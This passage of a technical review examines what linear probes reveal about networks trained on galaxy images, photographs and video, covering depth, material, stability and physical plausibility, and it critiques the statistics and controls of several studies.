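The result on leftover mass has the same problem. Duraphe and colleagues define leftover mass as mass minus the best straight-line prediction of it from luminosity, so it has no correlation with luminosity in the fitted galaxies. They find that its direction is nearly perpendicular to the luminosity direction and take this as a sign that AstroPT represents leftover mass as a distinct factor, reasoning that the two directions would align if the network used luminosity as a stand-in for mass. But ridge probes are linear in their labels, so if all three probes use the same λ, the leftover-mass probe is the mass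 probe minus a multiple of the luminosity probe, and the three directions lie in one plane. The published angles fit this. In the largest next-patch version, the mass direction is 24 degrees from luminosity and 77 degrees from leftover mass. These add up to 101 degrees, and the measured angle between luminosity and leftover mass is 100 degrees.

If AstroPT encoded luminosity and nothing else about mass, the probe for leftover mass would fit noise. In a space with many dimensions, a direction fitted to noise is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction, so both hypotheses predict roughly what Duraphe and colleagues found. The researchers also say that the directions become more perpendicular in larger models, but this is true only of the versions that fill in hidden patches. In the versions that predict the next patch, the angle goes from 83 degrees to 100, which is slightly further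 from a right angle.

The held-out R² for leftover mass is better evidence. It is small but clearly above zero, so the activations carry some information about mass beyond luminosity. Colour is a plausible source, since redder galaxies tend to have more mass for the light they emit.

The angles between the probes show that probes for two quantities rely on overlapping activations, but not that the network learned how the quantities are related. The overlap matters to anyone who wants to change one quantity without changing the other. To test how much of the alignment between redshift and mass comes from the catalogue, one could refit the probes using only galaxies luminous enough for the survey to detect at every distance in the sample. If the alignment disappeared, it would have come from the survey's selection of galaxies.

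### Networks trained on ordinary photographs

Another test uses networks trained on few, if any, galaxy images. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) compared eleven families of networks, most of them trained on everyday pictures. They fitted linear probes using 45,000 galaxies that had both visible-light images from the ground-based Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) and near-infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). They split the galaxies into ten parts and tested the probes on each part after fitting them on the other nine.

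The table gives the R² for some of the largest networks. ViT is trained to classify pictures, ViT-MAE to fill in hidden patches, DINOv3 to compare views, and CLIP to match pictures with captions. I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are trained to predict activations, rather than pixels, for hidden parts of a picture or video. "Star formation" in the table means the specific star formation rate.

| Network | Trained on | HSC: redshift | HSC: mass | HSC: star formation | JWST: redshift | JWST: mass | JWST: star formation |
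|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroPTv2 Large | Galaxy images | 0.453 | 0.559 | 0.510 | 0.531 | 0.802 | 0.360 |
| V-JEPA 2 Giant | Photographs and video | 0.450 | 0.560 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.810 | 0.457 |
| I-JEPA Giant | Photographs | 0.424 | 0.528 | 0.506 | 0.555 | 0.790 | 0.416 |
| ViT Huge | Labelled photographs | 0.434 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.722 | 0.358 |
| ViT-MAE Huge | Photographs | 0.372 | 0.486 | 0.470 | 0.357 | 0.668 | 0.310 |
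| CLIP Large | Web images and captions | 0.435 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.736 | 0.385 |
| DINOv3 7B | Web images | 0.421 | 0.495 | 0.489 | 0.528 | 0.704 | 0.421 |

V-JEPA 2 matches or beats the specialist galaxy network on nearly every quantity. Borrell and colleagues checked each network's training data. ViT, ViT-MAE and I-JEPA were trained on versions of ImageNet, which has no galaxy category, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on ImageNet and video. CLIP and DINOv3 were trained on web images, which may include some galaxies.

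AstroPTv2 was also tested outside its training data here, since its training images came from the DESI Legacy Survey and not from HSC or JWST. But Smith and Sourav found no advantage for AstroPT over CLIP even on Legacy Survey images. The largest CLIP scored 0.614 for mass and the largest AstroPT 0.611. For redshifts measured from spectra, CLIP scored 0.848 and the best AstroPT 0.807.

Given these results, a successful probe is weak evidence that a network has learned astrophysics. A network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles has had almost no chance to learn how a galaxy's light relates to its mass. It can supply general measurements of brightness, colour, size and texture, and the probe then learns from about 40,000 labelled galaxies how these relate to mass.

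Comparing networks only with each other also doesn't show how well a few simple measurements would predict the same quantities. For the JWST images that Cheng and colleagues studied, a single brightness value and the redshift together predicted mass with an R² of 0.807, compared with 0.780 for the image network.

The images limit what any probe can recover. JWST's near-infrared images mostly show long-lived stars, which make up much of a galaxy's stellar mass, and all the networks in the table predict mass better from JWST images than from HSC images. Recent star formation shows up more in the bluer light that HSC records, and the networks predict it better from HSC images.

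Larger networks generally did better. Borrell and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 for HSC and 0.51 for JWST between the number of weights and the average R². PaliGemma 2 was an exception. It attaches language models of different sizes to an image encoder of fixed size, and the version with 28 billion weights scored lower than the one with 3 billion. Probes at each layer showed that the physical information became harder to decode as it passed through the language model.

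### Do different networks converge on one representation?

Borrell and colleagues ran this comparison to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as networks become larger and train on more varied tasks, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The proposed reasons are that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that training favours simple solutions. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall.

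Gröger and colleagues suggested a weaker version in 2026, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It holds that different networks come to represent the same things as similar, but do not come to share an overall arrangement. Similarly, two maps could show the same nearest neighbours for every town but place the regions of the country differently.

To measure local agreement, Borrell and colleagues found each galaxy's ten nearest neighbours in two activation spaces, calculated the share that appeared in both lists, and subtracted the share expected by chance. They used a separate measure for the overall arrangement. Within families of networks, pairs that predicted physical quantities better also shared more neighbours, with rank correlations of about 0.7. The overall measure showed no significant trend. Borrell and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the Aristotelian version.

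DINOv3 went against the trend. Its larger versions agreed more with the large network used as their teacher but less with unrelated networks. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the later tests after seeing this, so those results describe only the families that had followed the trend more closely.

Agreement is also small in places. Borrell and colleagues compared the networks' activations for HSC images with those of Specformer, a network trained only on galaxy spectra. Agreement ranged from 0.5% to 1.4%, which is well above chance in a sample of 18,600 galaxies, but even 1.4% means only about one shared neighbour for every seven galaxies. Some of this agreement could come from colour alone, because a spectrum records how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength, and images in three colour bands contain a coarse version of the same information. This weakens their argument that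 any agreement must come from the galaxies' physics because images and spectra have essentially no simple statistics in common.

They also removed the probe directions for redshift, mass and star formation from pairs of networks. Agreement about neighbours fell by 7% of its value on average, whereas removing the same number of random directions raised it by 7%. This suggests that the information the probes use contributes to the agreement. However, a random direction usually accounts for little of the variation between galaxies, so a fairer comparison would remove directions that account for as much variation as the probe directions do.

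*Gestalt* makes use of the partial agreement. Smith and Sourav took 22 frozen networks from eight families and rescaled each one's activations so that no direction dominated. They then joined the activations and compressed them to 1,024 numbers per galaxy, without using labels. Linear probes on these numbers beat every individual network on 19 of 21 measures. For JWST images, R² rose from 0.565 with the best single network to 0.658 for redshift, from 0.810 to 0.848 for mass, and from 0.457 to 0.482 for specific star formation.

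Combining more networks raised the average R² from 0.501 with two to 0.589 with eight and 0.615 with all 22. Choosing networks from different families helped more than choosing at random. Combining them would have gained little if they had already converged, so the networks evidently still differ in which information is easy to decode from them.

### Why a cosine can change sign

Smith and Sourav also measured the angles between probe directions. On HSC images, the cosine between the redshift and mass directions was negative for all 22 networks, although Malmquist bias makes redshift and mass correlate positively in the catalogue. This is hard to reconcile with Borrell and colleagues' statement that all their networks capture the expected relationships, because the two studies share these networks and the same set of galaxies. The cosine was positive in the combined representation, and Smith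 and Sourav interpret this as a sign that combining the networks organised the physical quantities more consistently.

The negative cosines show that a correlation between two labels doesn't always determine the sign of the cosine between their probes. The earlier derivation assumed that whatever separates the two labels is unrelated to the activations. When the activations carry some of it, the cosine also depends on how the units vary together. Suppose two units have the same spread and correlate at 0.98. A mass probe computes twice the first unit minus the second, and a redshift probe computes twice the second minus the first. The cosine between the probes is −0.8, but the two units nearly always rise and fall together, so a galaxy with a high predicted mass usually has a high predicted redshift, and the predictions correlate at 0.83.

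Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a cosine that takes this into account:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. This weighted cosine is equal to the correlation between the two probes' predictions. Ying and colleagues tested it on language models by asking how well a probe fitted on one dataset would work on another. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. They haven't tested it on image networks.

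Given the formula, the change of sign in *Gestalt* may have a simpler explanation. The compression step produces uncorrelated numbers, which Smith and Sourav then scaled to have the same spread before fitting the probes. Σ is therefore close to the identity matrix, and the ordinary and weighted cosines are nearly the same. A positive value is then expected, given the correlation between redshift and mass in the catalogue. Calculating the weighted cosine for each of the 22 original networks would settle this. If those values are also positive, combining the networks changed the coordinates but not the relationship between the predictions.

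## What do networks trained on photographs encode about a scene?

For photographs of rooms and objects, researchers can often train a probe on measured values, because a depth camera records the distance to each visible point. A probe for stellar mass has to be trained on catalogue values that are themselves estimates. Photographs also show several physical properties at once, including depth, surface orientation, shadows, materials and which object rests on which. Some of these are much easier to read from a network than others.

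### Depth inside an image generator

Stable Diffusion turns a caption into a picture. During training, its network learns to predict the random noise added to a compressed photograph, given the noisy version and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps. Version 1 received no depth information during training.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether the network encodes depth anyway. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing distorted or otherwise unsuitable ones. A generated scene has no true depth, so they took labels from MiDaS, a network trained to estimate relative depth from a single photograph. Linear probes fitted on 246 pictures had an average error of 0.47 on MiDaS's scale when tested on the other 371. The best probe on the same network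 with random weights had an error of 0.95.

The probes could already predict depth at step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person, with an error of 0.53. A probe on the separate network that compresses the picture had an error of 0.84 even at the last step, so the depth information wasn't simply in the compressed picture.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion uses this information by changing it. They shifted a finished picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction, then ran the generator again from the same caption and starting noise. During the first three steps only, they adjusted the activations until the probes predicted the shifted map. Over 1,855 such edits, the new pictures' depth matched the shifted map better than the original pictures' depth did, with a median error of 0.63 compared with 1.02.

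This shows that the edited activations affect the output, but it is less clear that they represent distance. Shifting a depth map also shifts the outline of the main object, and editing a probe for that outline alone moved objects too. A small set of handmade edits comes closer to testing distance. Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth map and gradually increased its depth. The object appeared farther away, and in some pictures it became blurred, like the background of a portrait, although the edit specified only depth. (It also became smaller, but they had shrunk it in the edited map themselves.)

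StyleGAN, a different kind of generator, gave a similar result. It is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from photographs, and a list of numbers, w, determines each picture. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) found a fixed offset d such that, for every generated scene, w + d produces the depth map of the picture that w produces. They did not change any of StyleGAN's weights. Other offsets gave maps of surface orientation, of albedo (the surface's own colour) and of shading (the light falling on it). They searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet multiplying the two maps approximately reproduces the picture, as it should if the maps are correct.

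StyleGAN's depth maps differed from a reference depth network's by 0.102 on average, while those of four other depth networks differed from the reference by 0.124 to 0.139. This comparison is biased towards StyleGAN, because the search chose the offset to match that reference. StyleGAN's maps of surface orientation were less accurate than those of specialised networks, with an error of 0.083 compared with about 0.050.

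As a control, Bhattad and colleagues looked for an offset that swaps the left and right halves of a picture and didn't find one, so an offset can't produce just any transformation. But swapping halves moves everything across the picture. An arbitrary recolouring of objects would have been a harder test, because it leaves everything in place, as a depth or albedo map does. The method fails on real photographs, because current ways of finding a w for a given photograph don't preserve the structure that the offsets rely on.

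### Which properties can a linear probe read?

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, designed a test for any network and any property that people can annotate. They averaged the network's activations over each of two regions in a real photograph and gave a linear classifier the difference between the averages. The classifier answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether region A is farther away than region B. Its score is the probability, in percent, that it ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

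In the table, DINOv2 is trained to compare views and fill in hidden patches, VQGAN is trained to generate pictures piece by piece, and OpenCLIP is a version of CLIP.

| Question about regions A and B | DINOv2 | Stable Diffusion | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Is B the shadow of A? | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 94.5 | 96.3 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
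| Does B support A? | 92.8 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
| Are they the same material? | 83.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 65.5 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 82.1 | 86.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

The regions' positions in the picture may explain much of the high scores. Zhan and colleagues included a depth pair only if one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. In photographs of rooms, the lower part of the picture usually shows what is closer. A shadow usually touches its object, and a supported object usually sits just above its support. The main comparison doesn't include a classifier given only the regions' positions, so we can't tell how much the activations add.

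The low scores can also be misleading. For questions where the order of the regions doesn't matter, the classifier receives the absolute difference between the two regions for each unit. Suppose a network encoded surface orientation perfectly, as the direction (x, y, z) in which each surface faces. In a corridor, the left wall faces (1, 0, 0), the right wall (−1, 0, 0), the floor (0, 1, 0) and the ceiling (0, −1, 0). The absolute differences are (2, 0, 0) for the two walls, (0, 2, 0) for floor and ceiling, and (1, 1, 0) for floor and left wall. The last is the average of the other two, so a linear classifier must give the perpendicular pair the average of the parallel pairs' scores, and can't rank it above both. A poor score for perpendicular planes could therefore come from a network that does encode orientation. Zhan and colleagues note that material and occlusion may need more than a linear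 probe.

### Depth in one view, and consistency across views

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) set the harder task of predicting the depth and orientation of the surface at every pixel. They saw no reason to expect a network to encode geometry linearly, so they used a nonlinear probe, which takes several layers as input.

They also tested whether activations stay consistent when the camera moves, this time without a trained probe. For each point in one picture of an object, they found the point with the most similar activations in another picture of it, and checked whether both were the same physical point.

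The table shows the percentage of pixels in indoor scenes whose predicted depth is within 25% of the measured value, and the percentage whose predicted surface orientation is within 11.25 degrees. It also shows the percentage of correct matches for objects after small and large changes of viewpoint. The matching results come from whichever of four layers did best on average.

| Network | Training target | Depth | Orientation | Matches, 0–30° | Matches, 90–120° |
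|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Comparing views, hidden patches | 93.4 | 62.0 | 90.6 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 39.6 | 91.5 | 22.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Removing noise | 82.6 | 58.3 | 91.2 | 11.1 |
| MiDaS | Depth | 78.7 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 22.9 |
| MAE | Hidden patches | 67.9 | 44.6 | 76.9 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 52.1 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 10.7 |

Probes predict depth better from DINOv2's features than from MiDaS's, although MiDaS was trained to predict depth. El Banani and colleagues say it is unclear why training a network to compare views would have this effect. The probe can't account for all of DINOv2's performance, since a probe of the same design does badly on CLIP.

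CLIP's result doesn't contradict the 99.2 that Zhan and colleagues report for OpenCLIP, a much larger network of the same type, because the tasks are very different. El Banani and colleagues found that CLIP's predictions mostly reflected rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Such rules help a lot with ordering two regions at clearly different distances, but they are of little use for tracing the shape of a chair. The training target doesn't fully explain CLIP's result either, since a CLIP network with a convolutional design instead of a transformer scored 78.1 for depth.

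All the networks get much worse at matching when the viewpoint changes a lot. Stable Diffusion typically confuses parts of the same kind, such as one chair leg with another. El Banani and colleagues conclude that the networks are not consistent in three dimensions. But depth is distance from the camera, so a point's depth changes when the camera moves. A network that encoded depth perfectly would have different activations for the same point in different views, which could make matching harder. The test shows that the activations lack a stable description of each point on an object, but they could still contain good depth information for each view.

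Later work has improved single-view depth estimation. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports 96.4% of pixels within the same 25% margin for a depth estimator built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, though it uses a different probe from El Banani and colleagues. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested whether activations from some views of an object help to identify its parts in other views. DINOv3 did better than DINOv2 and the original DINO, while several newer networks trained with language did substantially worse.

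Networks that process one picture at a time remain weaker at staying consistent across views. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) used a probe to predict surface orientation in one shared set of coordinates instead of relative to each camera. DINOv2's results were visibly inconsistent between views, and a version that processes several views together did better. *Splat and Distill* (2026) instead retrains DINOv2 using three-dimensional reconstructions.

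The largest change has come from networks trained on video. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on frozen activations from four frames of a video to predict depth, the camera's movement, and the position of every visible point in the first frame's coordinates. On videos of large, cluttered scenes, the errors were as follows.

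| Network | Trained on | Depth error | Point position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | Photographs | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA | Video | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| WAN2.1-14B, a video generator | Video | 0.323 | 1.051 |
| Fast3R | Three-dimensional reconstruction | 0.514 | 1.379 |

V-JEPA is worse than DINOv2 on depth but much better on position, so good depth in each frame doesn't guarantee a coherent scene. The video generator beats even Fast3R here, though Fast3R stays slightly ahead on a dataset of single-object videos that it was trained on. The labels came from another network, VGGT, which builds on DINO. Any resulting bias probably favoured DINOv2, which makes the video generator's lead more convincing. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap in position to the exchange of information between frames. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to combine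 all the information across frames.

### Depth without a check on physical plausibility

A network can estimate depth well on ordinary photographs by relying on cues that usually go with depth. Edges are one such cue, since many mark the boundary of an object. In *Geometric Collapse*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the edges make no physical sense. They took 15 large edge segments from each photograph, rotated them by up to 60 degrees, moved them by up to a quarter of the picture's width and height, and darkened the pixels where they landed. This put strong lines across smooth surfaces.

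They measured how much this changed each depth network's prediction for the original photograph, and divided that by the change caused by equally strong fine-grained noise. A ratio of 1 means that the edges changed the prediction no more than the noise did.

| Change to the photograph | MiDaS v2.1 | MiDaS DPT | DepthAnything v1 | DepthAnything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise where the moved edges would be | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
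| Noise along edges in their original places | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.71 |
| Moved, rotated and darkened edges | 1.88 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 3.20 |

The two DepthAnything networks were affected even though they build on DINOv2, which contains strong depth information. Two depth estimators built on image-generation methods were less affected, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.11.

The error spreads beyond the altered pixels, but most of it is local. Zhang, Qi and colleagues describe the failure as global, citing as evidence that replacing the predictions at the altered pixels with the original ones removed only 47% of the error. But their error measure is a root mean square, so the remaining 53% corresponds to about 0.53² = 28% of the squared error. The other 72% was at the altered pixels, which covered about 36% of the picture.

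The right answer for these pictures is also debatable. Dark lines across a room could be paint on the wall or wires in front of it, so a network that predicts wires is predicting something physically possible. The study does show that these networks readily predict differences in depth at edges, even when the rest of the scene gives little support for them. The researchers claim only that the networks do this, not that they are incapable of representing physical plausibility.

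They also found that adding the edges reduced the error against measured depth, from 4.08 to 3.51 metres for DepthAnything V2, and they take this as a sign that standard scores miss the problem. This result needs caution because an error of four metres in a room suggests that something went wrong in converting the predictions to metres. El Banani and colleagues' probe on DINOv2 had an error of only 0.33 metres on the same dataset.

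### Material, and the training it took

Zhan and colleagues read material less well than some other properties. In *Φeat*, Vecchio, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) changed the training to try to improve this. Ordinary view-comparing training teaches a network to give similar activations to altered crops of the same photograph, even if one crop of a chair shows wood and another shows fabric. The crops' colour and brightness are also changed at random, which encourages the network to ignore some of the cues that distinguish materials.

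Φeat (pronounced "phi-eat") starts from DINOv3 and continues training on about a million computer-generated pictures. The two views it learns to match now show the same material on different shapes and under different lighting, and an added training objective pushes different materials apart. To test this, Vecchio and colleagues picked a patch in a picture and selected all patches whose activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it. They measured the overlap between this selection and the true material region as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap was 0.599 for DINOv3 and 0.776 for Φeat.

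The fixed threshold may explain part of the gain, because 0.5 is a poor cut-off for DINOv3 if its similarities are higher or lower overall. A second error measure, probably calculated before applying the threshold, improved only from 0.271 to 0.265.

Training the network to match crops from a single rendering raised the overlap to 0.748, and adding different shapes and lighting raised it only to 0.753, so most of the improvement in selecting materials didn't depend on the physical variation that motivated the method. The variation mattered more in a test that assigned whole pictures to 16 material classes by their nearest neighbours. Accuracy there was 0.345 with single renderings, 0.513 with varied ones and 0.643 with the extra target. DINOv3 scored 0.600 in the main comparison (the table of training steps gives 0.563, which is DINOv2's score elsewhere in the paper).

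Even without the extra training used for Φeat, networks probably encode material in a decodable form, though not prominently. DINOv3 named materials well above chance, and a linear classifier could extract a good deal about material from DINOv2. But cosine similarity compares whole activation vectors, so it mostly reflects whatever varies most, which in DINOv3 seems to be the object's identity. Comparing linear probes for material before and after the extra training would show whether that training added information or mainly rearranged it.

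### Towers that a probe can judge and the model can't

Whether a stack of blocks will stand depends on support, which Zhan and colleagues could identify fairly well from photographs. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) studied judgements of stability in Qwen3-VL, a model that takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. Their simulated towers had two to four equal cubes with only the top one off-centre, so a tower would fall if the top cube was offset by more than half its width.

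Linear probes fitted to the model's activations for 600 pictures accurately decoded both the offset and the tower's stability at every layer, before the model had any training on towers. But when asked whether a tower was stable, the model was much less accurate than the probes.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues interpret this as competence that the model fails to turn into performance. However, they also note that the camera and block size never change, so a small set of pixels along the picture's centre line is enough to determine stability. This weakens their interpretation, because a probe could succeed on almost any activations that preserve those pixels, even if the model encodes nothing about support itself. Probes on the raw pixels, or on towers seen from varied angles, would help distinguish the two explanations.

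After training with rewards on the stability question, the model answered 94.3% of new simulated cases correctly, but only 60% of cases with photographs of real wooden towers, which is below the human average. Another copy, trained with rewards to move the top cube to the centre, became almost perfect at it. That task requires the offset, which also determines stability, yet this copy judged stability correctly only 78.8% of the time. A copy that learned to move the cube from worked examples judged stability correctly 62.4% of the time.

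Learning to centre the block did help with later training on stability, at least in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL. Versions that had learned to centre it from worked examples reached 78% to 84% on the stability question after 100 further training steps on that question. The original model did worse after the same 100 steps, even though all its answers were by then in the right format.

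## Can networks trained on images or video tell possible from impossible motion?

Judging whether a movement is possible takes a sequence of frames, while one picture is enough to judge whether a tower of blocks will stand. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, every frame looks normal and only the sequence is wrong. Developmental psychologists show infants two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, and measure which scene the infants look at longer. Researchers have adapted this design to test networks, using pairs of videos that match except for one physical violation, so guessing which video is impossible gives 50% accuracy.

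Three benchmarks are often used. IntPhys has 360 labelled clips of simple rendered scenes, in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump. LikePhys has 650 pairs of clips in 12 scenarios, including colliding balls, draped cloth and flowing water, with violations such as reversed gravity. IntPhys2 has 506 more realistic pairs, some with a moving camera, and people get 96.4% of them right.

### A video as a path through activation space

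Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, tested four frozen networks trained only on still images: DINOv2, DINOv3, and two that imitate the primate visual system, CORnet-S and VOneNet. They ran each video frame through a network separately and averaged the activations over the picture, so each frame is a point in activation space and a video is a path. They hypothesized that possible events give smoother paths than impossible ones.

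Write zₜ for the point of frame t and vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ for the step to the next frame. GEOPHYS calculates five numbers from these steps. Speed variation is how much the length of the steps varies. The turning angle between one step and the next gives two numbers, its average and its variation. Acceleration is the average squared length of vₜ₊₁ − vₜ. The prediction residual is the average error of a linear formula that predicts each point from the points before it. The turning angle is

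θₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (|vₜ||vₜ₊₁|) ).

Suppose a network has two units and a video has three frames. If the three frames map to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), both steps are (1, 0) and the turning angle is 0°. If the object suddenly jumps and the third frame maps to (2, 1) instead, the second step is (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between the steps is then 1/√2, so the path turns by 45°. The step length also rises from 1 to 1.41, and the squared acceleration rises from 0 to 1.

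Real paths are much rougher. On LikePhys, the average turning angle in DINOv3 was 102° for possible videos and 105° for impossible ones. If steps went in unrelated directions, the angle between them would average about 90°, so even in possible videos each step tends to partly undo the one before. The difference is only about three degrees, but impossible videos had the larger average angle in all 57 combinations of network and layer.

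The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the impossible video.

| Method | LikePhys | IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model | 56.4 | 57.5 |
| Linear probe on DINOv3 | 62.4 | 55.5 |
| GEOPHYS, one network at a time | 77.6 to 80.8 | 58.8 to 61.7 |
| GEOPHYS, majority of four networks | 90.9 | 77.5 |
| GEOPHYS, most confident of four networks | 98.3 | 93.3 |

### How GEOPHYS reached 98.3% and 93.3%

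For each network, the test uses one of the five numbers, taken from one layer. Internò and colleagues say they chose the layer and the number using a set-aside part of LikePhys. They picked the layer with the largest gap in turning angle, then the number with the highest accuracy. This was variation in turning angle for the two DINO networks, variation in speed for CORnet-S and acceleration for VOneNet. But the accuracies they list for this choice match the final LikePhys scores to the nearest percent, so it isn't clear how separate the set-aside videos were from those used for the final scores.

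For IntPhys2, they switched DINOv3 and CORnet-S from the LikePhys layers to layers that scored higher on IntPhys2 itself. This raised DINOv3 from 58.9% to 60.5% and CORnet-S from 57.7% to 61.1%. These gains make up a large part of the two models' lead over V-JEPA 2, the best earlier model, at 57.5%. The scores by difficulty are also hard to reconcile with the overall scores. VOneNet scores 52.9% on easy pairs, 52.0% on medium ones and 50.0% on hard ones, but 61.7% overall.

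The headline scores come from combining the networks. The stated rule takes the answer for each pair from the network with the most extreme score. This is fair, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it is hard to see how it could reach 93.3% on IntPhys2. Suppose four networks are each right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and their scores follow bell curves. The rule would then give the right answer about 68% of the time. A score above 90% is closer to what one would get by counting a pair as correct whenever *any* of the four networks is right, which would give 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.75% even if all four guessed independently at random.

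The single-network scores on LikePhys don't depend on the combination rule and are well above chance, but they are weak evidence of learned physics. VOneNet's score of 77.6% is nearly as high as DINOv3's, yet it comes from the network's first stage, a fixed bank of untrained filters that respond to edges at different angles. On videos of a running tap, VOneNet picks the impossible video only 19% of the time, while DINOv3 picks it 97% of the time. The 19% means that VOneNet's path is usually rougher for the possible video, so a rougher path doesn't reliably indicate impossible motion.

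Internò and colleagues also compared the paths with electrical recordings from human brains. When one object goes behind a screen and two come out, the speed of CORnet-S's path rises, and so does a brain signal that grows with the number of objects a person is tracking. When two objects go in and only one comes out, both signals are lower than in the matching possible video. The path therefore seems to follow the number of objects in view rather than the violation. While the objects are hidden, the brain signal stays high, but the difference in CORnet-S nearly disappears.

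The researchers deny that these networks represent or simulate physics, and call GEOPHYS a correlate of plausibility. They note that a video played backwards traces the same path, so the method can't distinguish a glass breaking from a glass reassembling itself. It may still be useful for choosing among generated videos. Using it to pick the best of 16 attempts raised one generator's score from 50.0 to 64.5 on PhysicsIQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with real footage of the same event. The chosen videos contained less motion than the generator's usual output, and less than the choices that would have maximised the PhysicsIQ score, so some of the gain may come from selecting videos with less motion.

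### What changes a third of the way through V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA was trained on video, so it had a chance to learn how things move. Its training task is to predict hidden activations, so researchers can also have it predict the activations of upcoming frames and measure its error, which they call "surprise". Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. Networks with random weights stayed close to 50%. On two other benchmarks, GRASP and InfLevel, V-JEPA scored 66% and 62%.

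These are best-case scores, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave each model its highest accuracy. They did this for every model, so it doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead. The scores also need to be compared with those of untrained networks with random weights, which scored 58.4% on GRASP's pairs about objects resting on supports. Smaller V-JEPA networks clearly beat the untrained networks on objects that vanish, but showed no significant advantage on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other.

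Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for the layer where this ability appears in V-JEPA 2. They fitted linear probes at every layer to classify IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. Accuracy stays near 50% in the early layers, jumps to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declines towards the output. The jump occurs at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns to fill in the pixels of hidden patches, has a similar jump, but its smaller versions don't show it reliably.

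Joseph and colleagues also found the jump for detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled, but not for counting objects or classifying photographs. The plausibility probe may therefore be detecting breaks in a sequence, since an IntPhys clip becomes impossible at a single frame.

Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 short videos of a rolling ball seen from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, to find out which physical variables become readable at this depth. Probes could read speed from the early layers but direction reliably only from the jump onwards. The earlier layers contain information about direction, but in a form tied to the ball's location, so a probe fitted on one half of the picture fails on the other. After the jump, the same probe works on both halves, and a single patch is often enough to tell which way the ball is rolling.

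### The case against an internal physics engine

A physics engine is software that keeps a short list of variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and updates them by fixed rules. Some cognitive scientists think people predict motion with something similar, while others think people rely on rules of thumb. Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 has no physics engine, and compare five predictions with their findings.

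| If the network had a physics engine | What Joseph and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| It would compute velocity first, then acceleration | Both become readable at the same depth |
| It would store horizontal and vertical velocity | Speed and direction describe the activations better |
| Different tasks would share the same motion variables | Direction and plausibility occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces |
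| Each variable would take up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens |
| Each object would have its own place in the activations | Many patches across the picture carry the direction |

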